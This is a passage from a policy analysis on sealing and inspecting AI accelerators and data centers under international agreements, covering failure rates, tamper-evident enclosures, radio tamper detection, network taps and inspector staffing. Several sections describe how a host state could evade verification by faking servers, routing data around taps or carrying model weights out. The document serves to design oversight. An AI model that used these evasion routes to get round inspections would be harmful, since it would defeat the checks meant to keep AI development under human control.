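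Those 220 faults amount to about 9% per GPU per year. At that rate, a rack of 72 GPUs would have 6.5 faults a year, and a site with 1,000 such racks would have about 18 a day. If each fault meant opening a rack, the site's technicians would break about 6,500 seals a year, more than a quarter as many as the IAEA checked worldwide in 2025.

Newer figures from Meta are lower. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Faulty GPUs and their memory caused 205 of the 678 interruptions. If each server held eight GPUs, as is common, that comes to about 3% per GPU per year, 2.3 faults a year for a 72-GPU rack, and six a day across 1,000 racks. Other faults may also need a technician:

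| Cause of interruption | Number | Does somebody have to touch the hardware? |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPUs and GPU memory | 205 | Often, if a restart doesn't clear the fault |
| Drives, expansion devices and other server parts | 165 | Sometimes, though a firmware bug caused some of the drive failures |
| Network switches and cables | 36 | Often, but perhaps outside the rack |
| Silent errors in calculations | 37 | Perhaps, for the seven servers responsible |
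| Software, timeouts, restarts, maintenance and unknown causes | 235 | Usually not |

If every fault in the first three rows needed a manual repair, technicians would open about 12 racks a day. Even that estimate could be too low, because the table counts interruptions to a job rather than repairs. Meta credits part of its improvement to aggressively isolating malfunctioning GPUs. An isolated GPU no longer interrupts the job, but somebody may still have to replace it.

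Figures from IBM suggest a similar range. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month on IBM's AI systems, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If that means 2–5% of eight-GPU servers fail each month, a site with 72,000 GPUs would have 6 to 15 failures a day.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a failure. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance detected 38,236 explicit failures in three months on 9,600 GPUs, or about four per GPU. Nearly all of them must have been resolved without a new part, or ByteDance would have replaced the whole cluster several times over. To plan inspections, an agency would need the operator's repair records, which companies rarely publish.

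New racks may also fail in different places. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) attributes most of the faults on the fast links between GPUs to failed switches. An NVL72 holds its nine switches in the same rack as its GPUs, so replacing a switch means opening the same door as replacing a GPU.

The host could also use each repair as an excuse to remove an accelerator. If it falsely declared one extra failure a day, it could remove 365 accelerators in a year, nearly the 400 in the earlier sampling example. Inspectors couldn't detect this from the number of declared failures, since even Meta's two failure rates differ by a factor of three. They would need to receive every accelerator declared failed, match it to their records and make sure nobody used it elsewhere.

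### Can repairs wait for an inspector?

Harack and colleagues warn that replacing chips would put verification at risk unless an inspector oversaw the work. They call for research into how much that oversight would slow operators down. At a very large site, inspectors could live nearby and attend 6 or 12 repairs a day. At a smaller one, the operator could leave broken hardware in place until the next visit.

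Large training jobs can already continue without immediate repairs. In the 54 days that Meta described, its staff had to intervene significantly only three times, because software handled everything else. Salpekar and colleagues keep spare GPUs on standby and restart only the part of the job that contains the failed server. Google moves a job away from a rack with a failed chip, according to *Morphlux* (2025), although there may not always be an unused set of servers to move it to.

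The cost of waiting depends on how much hardware each fault takes out of use. Suppose technicians open racks only during a monthly inspection, and accelerators fail at Meta's newer rate:

| What one fault puts out of use | Average share of accelerators idle |
|---|---|
| One accelerator | 0.13% |
| A tray of four | 0.5% |
| The whole rack of 72 | 9% |

Including the other hardware faults would roughly double these losses. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that developers would ordinarily consider a 1–2% cost increase significant, but that the threshold would be 5% if the increase were needed to comply with regulations. Monthly repairs therefore look affordable if the rest of a rack can keep working when a tray fails, but not if every fault stops the rack.

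Petrie and Aarne also consider never opening the enclosure and including enough spare accelerators to replace the ones that fail. Over four years, about 9 of 72 accelerators would fail at Meta's newer failure rate, and 22 at the older one. Nine spares might be tolerable, but 22 would be very wasteful. They expect spares to be easier to use in an NVL72, where every accelerator connects to central switches, than in a grid like Google's, where a failed accelerator disrupts the routes around it. A leaking pipe could still force somebody to open the rack in either design.

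### Chip, server, door or cable?

Inspectors can put seals at several levels, and none of them covers all three requirements:

| Place | What a seal there can catch | What it misses | Effect on repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip package | A substituted or opened accelerator | Extra accelerators, moved cables, and removal of the whole sealed package | Technicians can replace the package unopened, but an inspector has to record the new one |
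| Server or tray | Accelerators added or removed inside it | Removal of the whole server, and changes to outside cables | Replacing an internal part breaks one seal and puts about four to eight accelerators in doubt |
| Rack door | Servers removed or cables moved through the door | Entry through a panel or vent, and changes outside the rack | Every repair inside breaks the seal and puts all 72 accelerators in doubt |
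| Cable connectors | Cables unplugged or moved | A splice along the cable, or changed switch settings | Technicians may have to break several seals to take out one server |

A seal on the chip package could be simple. Harack and colleagues mention adhesive glitter and photographs as a possible way to identify chips if inspectors only need to check them occasionally. The random arrangement of the glitter would uniquely identify each chip. But the glue would have to survive years next to a very hot chip, and an inspector would have to open the server to photograph the glitter.

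Sealing both ends of every optical cable between 1,000 NVL72 racks and their back-end network would take one person more than two years of full-time work. The cables have about 144,000 ends, so at two minutes per seal the job would take 4,800 hours. It would take less work to seal only the places where two supposedly separate clusters could join, such as unused ports on the switches between them. The inspectors would still need some way to check the switches' settings, since the host could connect two clusters by changing them, without moving a cable.

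Using seals at two levels would leave inspectors less to reexamine after a repair. Suppose inspectors put a passive seal on each tray and an active seal on the rack door. When a technician replaces one tray, the door's log records the opening, and the seals on the other 17 trays show that those trays stayed shut. The inspector then has to reexamine four accelerators instead of 72. The host could also keep spare trays that inspectors have already examined and sealed. A technician could install one of these immediately and leave the broken tray, still sealed, for the next visit.

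This arrangement still wouldn't reveal whether a technician had taken out a sealed tray, used it elsewhere and brought it back before the inspector arrived. Harack and colleagues describe "liveness pings" that might help, in which an accelerator uses a secret key to answer a challenge every few seconds. Moving the accelerator would interrupt its replies, and timing later replies would limit how far away it could be, because no signal travels faster than light. But accelerators fail so often that a missing reply is poor evidence of tampering. The method also doesn't work if the host has copied the key, and it can't reveal an unregistered accelerator.

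### Sealing the walls as well as the door

A tamper-indicating enclosure shows signs of entry anywhere on its surface or in its volume. *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015) describes several ways to make or check one. The IAEA paints its own equipment cabinets with a powder process that makes repairs easier to see. Oak Ridge National Laboratory designed a conductive fabric to wrap around a container, with sensors that measure changes in the fabric's electrical resistance if somebody pierces it. Inspectors can also wrap a container in layers of printed plastic, shrink the plastic with heat and photograph the pattern.

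A fabric or plastic wrapper would block the air that an air-cooled rack needs, so wrappers suit equipment that is switched off. Eddy-current inspection is more practical for a working rack. The inspector measures the electrical and magnetic properties of a metal panel and compares the result with an earlier one. Drilling, cutting, plugging or rewelding the panel changes these properties. The method needs no special coating, which is useful because the host owns the rack and may not allow inspectors to modify it.

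Racks usually stand side by side in long rows, so an inspector may be unable to reach their side panels. Smartt and Gastelum note that active sensors have an advantage when inspectors can't get to the back or underside of an enclosure. Active sensors need power, and a data center has plenty of it, but the host controls the supply. Technicians scratch panels and bump into doors, so a coating that shows every mark could give many false alarms.

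Petrie and Aarne suggest ways to remove heat from an enclosure without leaving an easy way in. Air could pass through metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path to the accelerators. Liquid could circulate in a closed loop inside and pass its heat to a second loop at the boundary. An enclosure around just the chip could fit beneath its cooling plate, but it would have to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well.

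A large enclosure, such as a whole rack, is probably quicker to design than a small one because it doesn't have to fit tightly around a particular chip. But it contains more parts that can fail, and an intruder who gets through once can reach every accelerator inside.

### Does cheating require altering many devices?

The flexHEG proposal combines a secure enclosure with a processor that checks how an accelerator is being used. If somebody breaks in, the enclosure could permanently disable the accelerator or just record the tampering for an inspector to find. Petrie and Aarne argue that a record is enough for verification, as long as nobody could tamper with a large number of devices undetected. Disabling the accelerator becomes necessary when an agreement has to restrain a state that openly breaks it.

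They accept that some older seals can be broken, citing the Los Alamos team, but expect that breaking the seals on a large fraction of a data center's accelerators would probably be difficult to hide. The sampling calculations in the previous section support this expectation if each opening has an independent chance of leaving a visible mark. They support it much less if the host's method either leaves a recognizable mark every time or never leaves one.

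Tampering with more devices also takes more time and more people. If a pair of technicians needs two days to open and repair one enclosure, 50 enclosures would take them 100 days, which a state could easily arrange. Five thousand would take 10,000 days, so the host would need about 27 pairs to finish within a year. Any of those 54 people might reveal the operation, as a participant in the Sochi scheme did. For large violations, the risk of a leak may deter a host more than the inspection does.

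Petrie and Aarne concede that states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, and that the cost per device of doing so is hard to estimate. Only four products on sale have the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic equipment. Nobody has publicly broken those four, but researchers have broken an older IBM product. All these products protect cryptographic equipment, so designers would have to adapt the technology to accelerators and the heat they produce.

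Harack and colleagues are more cautious about tamper evidence, which they call "very difficult to achieve" against a state willing to spend significant time and resources. They agree that random inspection can constrain a host that has to modify a broad array of hardware. But if one altered device is enough, they consider it infeasible to guard against this by inspecting hardware after manufacture. Their example is a single compromised part that gives an outsider access to a protected group of chips and to large amounts of sensitive data.

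The two reports are compatible because Petrie and Aarne's argument applies only to cheating that involves many devices. Removing 400 accelerators is cheating of that kind, but altering a monitor may not be, particularly if one device reports on the network traffic of an entire cluster. A random sample will probably miss a single altered monitor, so inspectors should check every monitor whose failure could hide a serious violation.

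A better solution is to design the monitoring so that altering one device isn't enough to evade it. Harack and colleagues ask whether two or more independently designed recorders could watch the same network traffic, so that a mismatch between their records would alert the inspectors. The host would then have to tamper with every recorder in a way that kept their records consistent. The extra recorders would add cost, but there are far fewer monitors than accelerators.

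Hardware could also be altered before inspectors seal it. Harack and colleagues know of no way to check a finished advanced chip completely without destroying it, or to prove that two such chips are identical. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank IAPS, warns that attackers can tamper with cables, cooling and power systems before they are installed. The report is about foreign spies and saboteurs, but a treaty host could do the same to its own equipment. With several repairs a day, new parts would keep arriving, and a seal attached afterwards would not reveal earlier tampering.

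In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne proposed a project to build a tamper-evident enclosure for AI accelerators, ideally including tests by skilled attackers. They estimated that adapting existing methods would take 2 to 10 person-years, and that a design would be ready to deploy in one to three years. There doesn't seem to be a published test of such an enclosure on a working AI rack.

### Using radio waves to detect an opening

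Researchers have tested one kind of enclosure on a running server. Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Tamper Radio*, used the way radio waves bounce around inside a metal case as a fingerprint of its contents. It works like this:

1. One antenna inside the case sends a signal to another over a wide range of frequencies.
2. The system records how strongly each frequency arrives and stores the result as a reference.
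3. It keeps repeating the measurement and comparing it with the reference.
4. If the difference exceeds a threshold, it raises an alarm.

Opening the lid, moving a cable or inserting an object changes the radio waves' paths, so a few antennas can cover the whole inside of the case without a fragile mesh in the walls.

To test it, the team drilled hundreds of holes in the lids of two metal cases and had a robot push needles through them. In an empty aluminum box, the radio reliably detected a needle 0.1 mm thick, about the width of a hair, once it was at least 16 mm inside. A running Dell server was harder because its fans moved and its temperature changed with the workload. Over ten days, the radio reliably detected a needle 1 mm thick inserted 40 mm into the server.

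These needles simulated an intruder trying to read electrical signals. Removing a four-accelerator tray or rerouting a cable changes far more of the space inside, so an inspection agency could set a higher alarm threshold and get fewer false alarms. However, Petrie and Aarne point out that the tests used only metal probes, and Staat and colleagues warn that the radio may cover some parts of a complicated case poorly.

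A ten-day test on one server provides little evidence of how many false alarms to expect in a data center. A site with 1,000 NVL72 racks has 18,000 trays. If each tray had its own radio and the agency could tolerate one false alarm a day across the site, each radio would have to average 49 years between false alarms. Nobody can demonstrate that in ten days, but engineers could learn a lot by running a few hundred radios for a year.

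A treaty host also owns identical racks, which the original experiment didn't account for. The host can measure how the waves behave in one rack and try to feed a false signal to the receiver in another. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adding a circuit board with 64 small reflectors to a desktop computer. The system can switch each reflector between two states, which changes the paths of the waves. If it chooses the settings unpredictably, an intruder doesn't know which signal to imitate.

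The board also helps when the system has to use less bandwidth. The original system used 7 GHz, which could interfere with other radio users and break rules on who may use which frequencies. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues pushed a 0.3 mm needle 20 mm into the computer at 250 places. With the reflectors in a fixed setting, the system missed none of the insertions at the full bandwidth but 77.2% of them in a 20 MHz band. Across 50 random settings in the same narrow band, the share missed ranged from 36% to 70%.

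In real use, nobody can try every possible attack to find the best setting. The team found that it could instead choose the settings that made the received signal weakest, which requires no knowledge of the attack, and it reports that this makes a 20 MHz band workable. The team set the alarm threshold just high enough to avoid false alarms in its own measurements, so a longer test might have needed a higher threshold and missed more needles.

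Both prototypes protected a single computer, with the measuring equipment outside the case. A version for a rack would need an authenticated log and would need its electronics inside, where the host can't alter them. It would also need a battery, because Staat and colleagues say that any loss of power must count as a loss of integrity.

The radio has one clear advantage over a mesh or a coating. After a legitimate repair, it needs only a new reference measurement to start working again. But an inspector has to examine the rack before the radio takes that measurement, because anything the technicians left inside will become part of the reference.

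## Can a whole data-center hall be sealed?

An inspector who sealed a hall instead of its 1,000 racks might have only a dozen doors to check. But a hall also has walls, a floor and a ceiling, and holes through which power, data, coolant and air pass. How many of those holes can stay shut depends on whether the accelerators are running and how often technicians need to reach them:

| Opening | Accelerators shut down or stored | Running hall, no repairs between visits | Running hall, daily repairs |
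|---|---|---|---|
| Doors and loading bays | Seal them | Seal them, with active seals on fire exits | Watch them, and record everything that passes |
| Walls, floor and ceiling | Examine them at sealing and on each visit | Same, with sensors where inspectors can't look | Same, plus a check wherever technicians have worked |
| Power cables | Disconnect them and seal the ends | Measure and filter the power | Same |
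| Network cables | Disconnect them and seal the ends | Monitor every cable that leaves, and seal its connectors | Same, with a new check after each change |
| Coolant pipes and air ducts | Close them | Fit bends or grilles that block access, and seal the joints | Same, with hatches for maintenance |

Walls and floors are awkward because an inspector can't see what is behind them. The IAEA visits nuclear plants during construction to make sure they have no hidden rooms or pipes, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest doing the same for data centers. That comes too late for halls that already exist. For floors, MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) proposes a tempered glass plate under each rack, which would shatter if somebody tunneled under the building and drilled upwards. (MIRI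 is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Cankaya works.)

### Accelerators that are shut down or stored

Idle accelerators are the easiest to seal because they need no power, data or cooling, and nobody has to repair them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) treats shutdown as the fallback for an AI agreement. Where monitoring can't give enough assurance, the host would power the hardware off and inspectors would continuously verify that it stayed off.

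Intact seals would establish more in an unpowered hall than in a running one. If the accelerators never left the room and never had power, they computed nothing. This conclusion depends on what was in the room when the inspector sealed it, and it doesn't cover accelerators elsewhere.

Fake servers are a realistic worry. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a US indictment alleging that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro staged non-working replicas, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for servers already smuggled to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that equipment works and to look for tampering with its labels. For a shutdown, inspectors would have to do this before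 the power goes off, because a switched-off accelerator looks the same as a good dummy.

Storage also makes it possible to check every seal. An eight-accelerator server takes up roughly 0.15 cubic meters, so a steel container 6 meters long could hold 90 servers, or 720 accelerators, with about half its space left over. The 72,000 accelerators from a large hall would fit in 100 containers. At 15 minutes per seal, an inspector could examine one seal on each container in 25 hours, without relying on a random sample. The servers are most vulnerable during the move, when they pass through corridors and travel in trucks. Baker suggests video surveillance in transit as well as at data centers and storage sites.

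Leaving the accelerators in their racks avoids moving them, but the host can then restart them quickly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty text, would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10^24 calculations. Based on the draft's figure for the speed of Nvidia's H100 accelerator, 10,000 H100s running at half that speed would reach the limit in about 56 hours. An inspector who returned a month later would find the broken seals long after the run had finished.

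Inspectors would therefore want an alert as well as a record. An active seal on the main power switches or an electricity meter could send the alert. A hall with its equipment off uses little power beyond lighting, so a single NVL72 rack drawing 86 kilowatts would stand out. To avoid the meter, the host would have to bring in power from somewhere else. Alerts are less urgent for accelerators in distant containers, because the host would need days or weeks to reinstall them.

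### Checking by radio that a room is unchanged

Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023), in *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*, developed a way to check a closed room from another country. Like the radio system for server cases, it uses reflected radio waves as a fingerprint, in this case of a whole room and its contents. A host could record a fixed fingerprint and play it back. To prevent this, the team added 20 small aluminum mirrors, each on its own motor, so that every combination of angles gives a different signal. The check has four steps:

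1. During a single visit, the inspector installs the equipment and seals the room.
2. The inspector sets the mirrors to many random combinations, called challenges, and records the signal for each one. The host must not see this list.
3. Later, the inspector sends the host a challenge from the list. The equipment turns the mirrors, and the host has to send back the measured signal within a short time.
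4. The inspector compares the answer with the recorded one and never uses that challenge again.

The inspector can also send random challenges that aren't on the list. Nobody can check the answers to these, but the host doesn't know which challenges are on the list, so it has to answer all of them correctly. Tobisch and colleagues suggest sending a challenge about once a minute, so that the host has no time to tamper with the room between challenges.

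Unlike an active seal, this system has no secret key for the host to extract, and the inspector doesn't have to trust the equipment in the room. Only the undisturbed room should produce the correct answer. The method also needs no cameras where the host keeps secrets.

The team tested a prototype in a steel container with empty 55-gallon drums inside. For four weeks, while nobody disturbed the room, the same challenge produced nearly the same signal, though temperature and humidity caused some drift. Moving one drum by about 1 mm changed the signal by more than three standard deviations of its normal variation. Moving it 7.5 mm had as much effect as taking it out of the container.

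A threshold of three standard deviations may produce too many false alarms. If the variation followed a bell curve, an inspector who checked one answer a minute would get about two false alarms a day. Requiring several wrong answers in a row before raising an alarm would remove nearly all of them, and would still catch a missing drum because the answers would stay wrong indefinitely.

The system needs a large supply of secret challenges. Using one a minute for a year requires about 526,000, and the inspector would need 58 hours to record them at 0.4 seconds each. Mixing in nine random challenges for every real one would cut this to about six hours.

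### How long would the radio check stay secure?

The host can't measure every combination of mirror angles, because there are at least 10^18 that differ noticeably. But it could measure millions of them and train a neural network to predict the rest. It could then remove the accelerators and respond with the network's predictions.

Tobisch and colleagues tried this themselves. With about a million measurements, their best network could not produce convincing answers for a system with 16 to 20 mirrors. From how fast it improved, they estimated that an attacker would need about 3 million measurements to defeat 16 mirrors and 11 million to defeat 20. Collecting 11 million takes about eight weeks of continuous measurement, which is feasible for a host that has the equipment in its own building.

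Adding mirrors would protect a room for much longer. If the trend between those two estimates continued, 28 mirrors would protect it for about a year. The team assumes that better neural networks would reduce the data needed only by a constant factor. Even if that factor were ten, about 40 mirrors would still protect the room for a year. These figures are extrapolated from one small container, and machine learning has improved a great deal since 2023, so somebody should repeat the attack with current methods before an agreement relies on the system.

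### Would air, coolant and people defeat it?

This method is much harder to use in a working hall than in a quiet container. Moving air has very little effect on radio waves, but the moving metal in fans disturbs them. In the running server that Staat and colleagues tested, fans and changing temperatures made the radio less sensitive, but it still worked.

Radio can't detect coolant inside a metal pipe, but pumps make pipes vibrate and flexible hoses shift. Heat also causes movement. Steel expands by about 12 millionths of its length per degree Celsius, so a 50-meter row of steel racks grows by 1.2 mm if it warms by two degrees. The team could detect smaller movements than that in the container.

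An inspector could raise the alarm threshold, since the aim is to notice a missing server, not a 1 mm shift. But steel also hides what is inside it. The team moved and removed whole drums, but did not test whether it could tell when something had been taken out of a closed one. A closed steel rack might similarly hide the loss of a tray of accelerators, and the radio would be more likely to detect the person who came to take it.

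People are the one disturbance that would clearly defeat the method. A person walking through the hall changes the signal far more than moving a drum 7.5 mm does, so the answers would be wrong while staff were inside. If staff moved a cable, the old answers could remain useless after they left, and the inspector would then have to return and record a new list.

The method may also work less well in a larger space. The container had a volume of about 28 cubic meters. A hall with 1,000 racks, at 3 square meters per rack and 4 meters high, has more than 400 times that volume, so one missing server would probably be much harder to notice. Tobisch and colleagues mention data centers as a possible use but tested only static storage. The method looks promising for containers of stored accelerators, possible but untested for a running hall that nobody enters, and unsuitable for one with daily repairs.

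### A running hall that nobody enters

If the operator leaves failed accelerators in place until the next inspection, inspectors could seal the hall's doors for a month. If they then found every seal intact and the walls and floor sound, they could conclude that the hall still held the same accelerators, with the same cables between them.

Inspectors who found every seal intact would still not know what the accelerators had computed. The host could switch the hall from answering customers' questions to training a forbidden model by loading different software, without touching a seal. An electricity meter would show roughly how much work the hall did, but Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

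Seals can still help make some computations impractical. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 accelerators, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything outside. The slow links could carry text to and from users, but not the much larger flow of data that training across many groups normally needs. Inspectors would only have to check that nobody had replaced the slow links, which seals on the connectors could help them do without seeing any code.

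This works only if the bandwidth limit is very tight. Ansari cites a training project whose separate sites exchanged updates once every 38 minutes. In that time, a link of 1 gigabit per second can carry 285 gigabytes, about four times the size of a model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each. A link of 4 megabits per second can carry only about 1 gigabyte. Developers keep finding ways to train with less communication, so a limit that is tight enough today may be too loose in a few years, even if every seal is intact.

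### Sealing the devices that watch the traffic

To learn which computations ran, inspectors need evidence from the computers or from the data that goes in and out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes network taps on every wire that carries information between a cluster and the outside world. Each tap computes a hash, a short code that would change if the data changed, and only the hashes go to the inspector. The inspector can later pick some of the hashes and require the host to supply the matching data to a secure facility. The facility checks that the data matches the hashes, which invented data would not, and whether the work was allowed.

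Sealing a tap is a narrower task than sealing a hall, because the seal only has to show that nobody has opened the tap or moved the cable that runs through it. If the host switches a tap off, the hashes stop, and the inspector will notice without any seal. A more dangerous attack would leave the tap working and send data around it, so that every hash would be genuine but the record would be incomplete.

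MIRI surveyed ways to get around the taps. Optical fiber is less than a millimeter thick, so somebody could hide it in almost any solid object. Data can also leave without a dedicated cable. In one experiment, researchers used ordinary memory chips as a radio transmitter and sent 100,000 bits per second through a concrete wall 15 cm thick. Power lines can carry millions of bits per second. An inspector could find every seal intact after data had left in any of these ways.

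MIRI proposes a metal enclosure around each group of eight racks, with cables, water and air passing through channels that have at least two right-angle bends. It would accept some leakage, but filters, jammers and listening devices would limit it to a few thousand bits per second. At 5,000 bits per second, copying a 70-gigabyte model would take more than three years.

Parts would cost an estimated $35,000 to $150,000 per group, at most about 0.5% of the price of the racks. That excludes guards and inspections. The design comes from a three-week research project, and nobody seems to have built a prototype. For the inspectors' own devices, MIRI suggests clear resin with reflective particles whose arrangement the inspectors have recorded, much like the Hydra seal. This would reveal tampering after manufacture but not during it.

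Baker and colleagues propose putting the taps and other sensors in tamper-evident enclosures and routinely inspecting a random sample. Whether a sample is enough depends on how many accelerators each device covers. A hall with 1,000 NVL72 racks has 125 groups of eight racks. If one tap covers each group, altering it frees 576 accelerators from monitoring, and an inspector who samples 10% of the taps has only about a 10% chance of checking the altered one. Checking all 125 would take about 31 hours, so inspectors should check them all.

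Sampling makes more sense if each accelerator has its own sensor, which Baker and colleagues think precise monitoring may require. The host would then have to alter 576 of 72,000 devices to free the same number of accelerators. A random sample of 400 would include at least one altered device about 96% of the time. Inspecting the sample would take 100 hours, and inspectors would still have to recognize the tampering.

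### A hall with daily repairs

At the failure rates in the previous section, technicians in a hall with 1,000 racks might open 6 to 12 racks a day. A passive seal on the hall door would be useless, and an active one would record a long list of legitimate openings. Intact seals elsewhere in the hall could still show that nobody had touched the taps, the spaces under the floor or the racks that didn't need repairs, but not what a technician did at an open rack or took out of the hall afterwards.

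A 70-gigabyte model fits on a flash drive, so a technician could carry it out in a pocket in a few minutes. Getting the same model out through the small leaks that MIRI is willing to tolerate would take more than three years. Technicians could also remove a working accelerator by claiming it was broken, or connect an extra fiber behind a rack.

Ordinary security rules don't solve this problem. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) allows only people with suitable clearance or authorization to enter a facility unescorted. That protects a company from outsiders and untrusted staff. But under an agreement between states, the inspectors are worried about the host's authorized staff, so they would need escorts or cameras of their own.

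Cankaya therefore wants continuous monitoring of who enters and leaves and which devices they handle inside. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count the chips and then install cameras, mainly to make sure that no declared chips leave. They think this could start immediately if the host allowed access. But Avellar and Grunewald warn that a host could use AI to fake the video feed for a remote inspection.

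Inspectors would need seals on the cameras as well. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes combining tamper-evident cameras and verifiable access controls with cryptographic reports from the chips about their identity and software. According to Aarne, much of this technology already exists, but nobody has written the precise standards an agreement would need to refer to.

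There is a good precedent for watching a gate instead of sealing it. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The arrangement lasted thirteen years. Accelerators are much harder to spot than missiles, though, and flash drives are harder still, so inspectors at a data center would have to search people as well as trucks.

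Continuous watching by inspectors is affordable at large sites but very expensive at small ones. Thirty inspectors could staff about six posts around the clock and, at $150,000 each, would cost $4.5 million a year. MIRI assumes a price of $4 million per rack, so the equipment in a 1,000-rack hall would cost $4 billion, and the inspectors would add about 0.1% of that each year. At a site with only one rack, a single post would need about five people and cost $750,000 a year, or 19% of the price of the rack.

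### Do the proposals really disagree?

None of these proposals relies on seals alone. In Cankaya's design, inspectors would check a random sample of items, including "any anti-tamper seals, if present". The main protection is continuous physical monitoring by cameras, sensors or guards from several backgrounds. Cankaya thinks full protection against tampering by a highly capable state is unlikely in the near future and may never come.

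Ansari is less worried by imperfect seals. Ansari's taxonomy divides attackers into companies, well-resourced groups and states. Ansari accepts that a state's laboratories could alter almost any chip, but altering thousands one by one would be implausibly expensive even for a state. Ansari concludes that governance hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof as long as an attack leaves evidence that inspectors can find later, as in the IAEA's system.

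Some of the apparent disagreement between Ansari and Cankaya comes from how many devices a cheater would have to alter, since Ansari is writing about chips and Cankaya about taps. Ansari also recognizes that inspections are labor-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. But they differ on whether a state's tampering will leave evidence. Cankaya expects a host to practise on copies until its method is reliable, while Ansari thinks inspection, laboratory analysis or inconsistent records could still expose the tampering.

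The Los Alamos tests support Cankaya on this point, but they don't prove that a state could defeat a new enclosure without leaving a trace. An agreement shouldn't rely on such an enclosure to reveal tampering until skilled testers have tried to defeat it undetected.

Baker and colleagues disagree with Cankaya about cameras. They describe six main layers of verification, which use features in the chips, network taps, analog sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. They list data-center cameras only among supplementary methods, which they consider too limited or too easy to circumvent to suffice on their own. Cankaya considers physical monitoring a prerequisite because the host could otherwise tamper with the taps. Baker and colleagues hope to protect their devices with trusted suppliers, random inspections and "ideally tamper-proofing", which Ansari considers unnecessary.

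Cankaya's argument is stronger for a hall with daily repairs, because people work near the taps every day and random inspections may come too late. Baker and colleagues' approach looks more reasonable for a hall that nobody needs to enter, because any visit would be suspicious.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring first and on-site inspection as a backstop. By monitoring they mean data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud services, not guards in a hall, so their recommendation gives Cankaya less support than it seems to. Such data could help to find an undeclared data center but would not reveal that somebody had bypassed a tap.

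*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls the IAEA's seals the most significant precedent for detailed hardware inspection. The comparison works well for accelerators in storage, which nobody needs to touch, but much less well for a running hall, where the host has a legitimate reason to open the doors every day.

### Draft texts and missing trials

No AI agreement in force as of December 2026 appears to require seals on accelerators or data centers. The proposed treaty mentioned above would at first give inspectors ongoing physical access to chips. It would also call for the development of monitoring features inside the chips to reduce the need for inspections later. Outside monitored facilities, it would ban any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. A single NVL72 rack would exceed that limit, and so would three ordinary eight-accelerator servers in the same building.

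Such a low limit would cover a huge number of small sites, which are too expensive to monitor continuously. The draft proposes bringing the chips together in fewer, monitored facilities, which would also leave fewer doors to guard. It acknowledges that the political will for a full agreement doesn't exist yet, and suggests starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

There also appears to be no published field trial of a sealed data-center hall, running or shut down. The taps are at an early stage too. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

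The cheapest first trial would use stored accelerators. A company could fill a steel container with retired servers, seal it, install the radio equipment and leave it for a year. One team could try to remove a server unnoticed while another tried to detect the removal. Because the servers would be off, the trial wouldn't expose customer data or interrupt any work.
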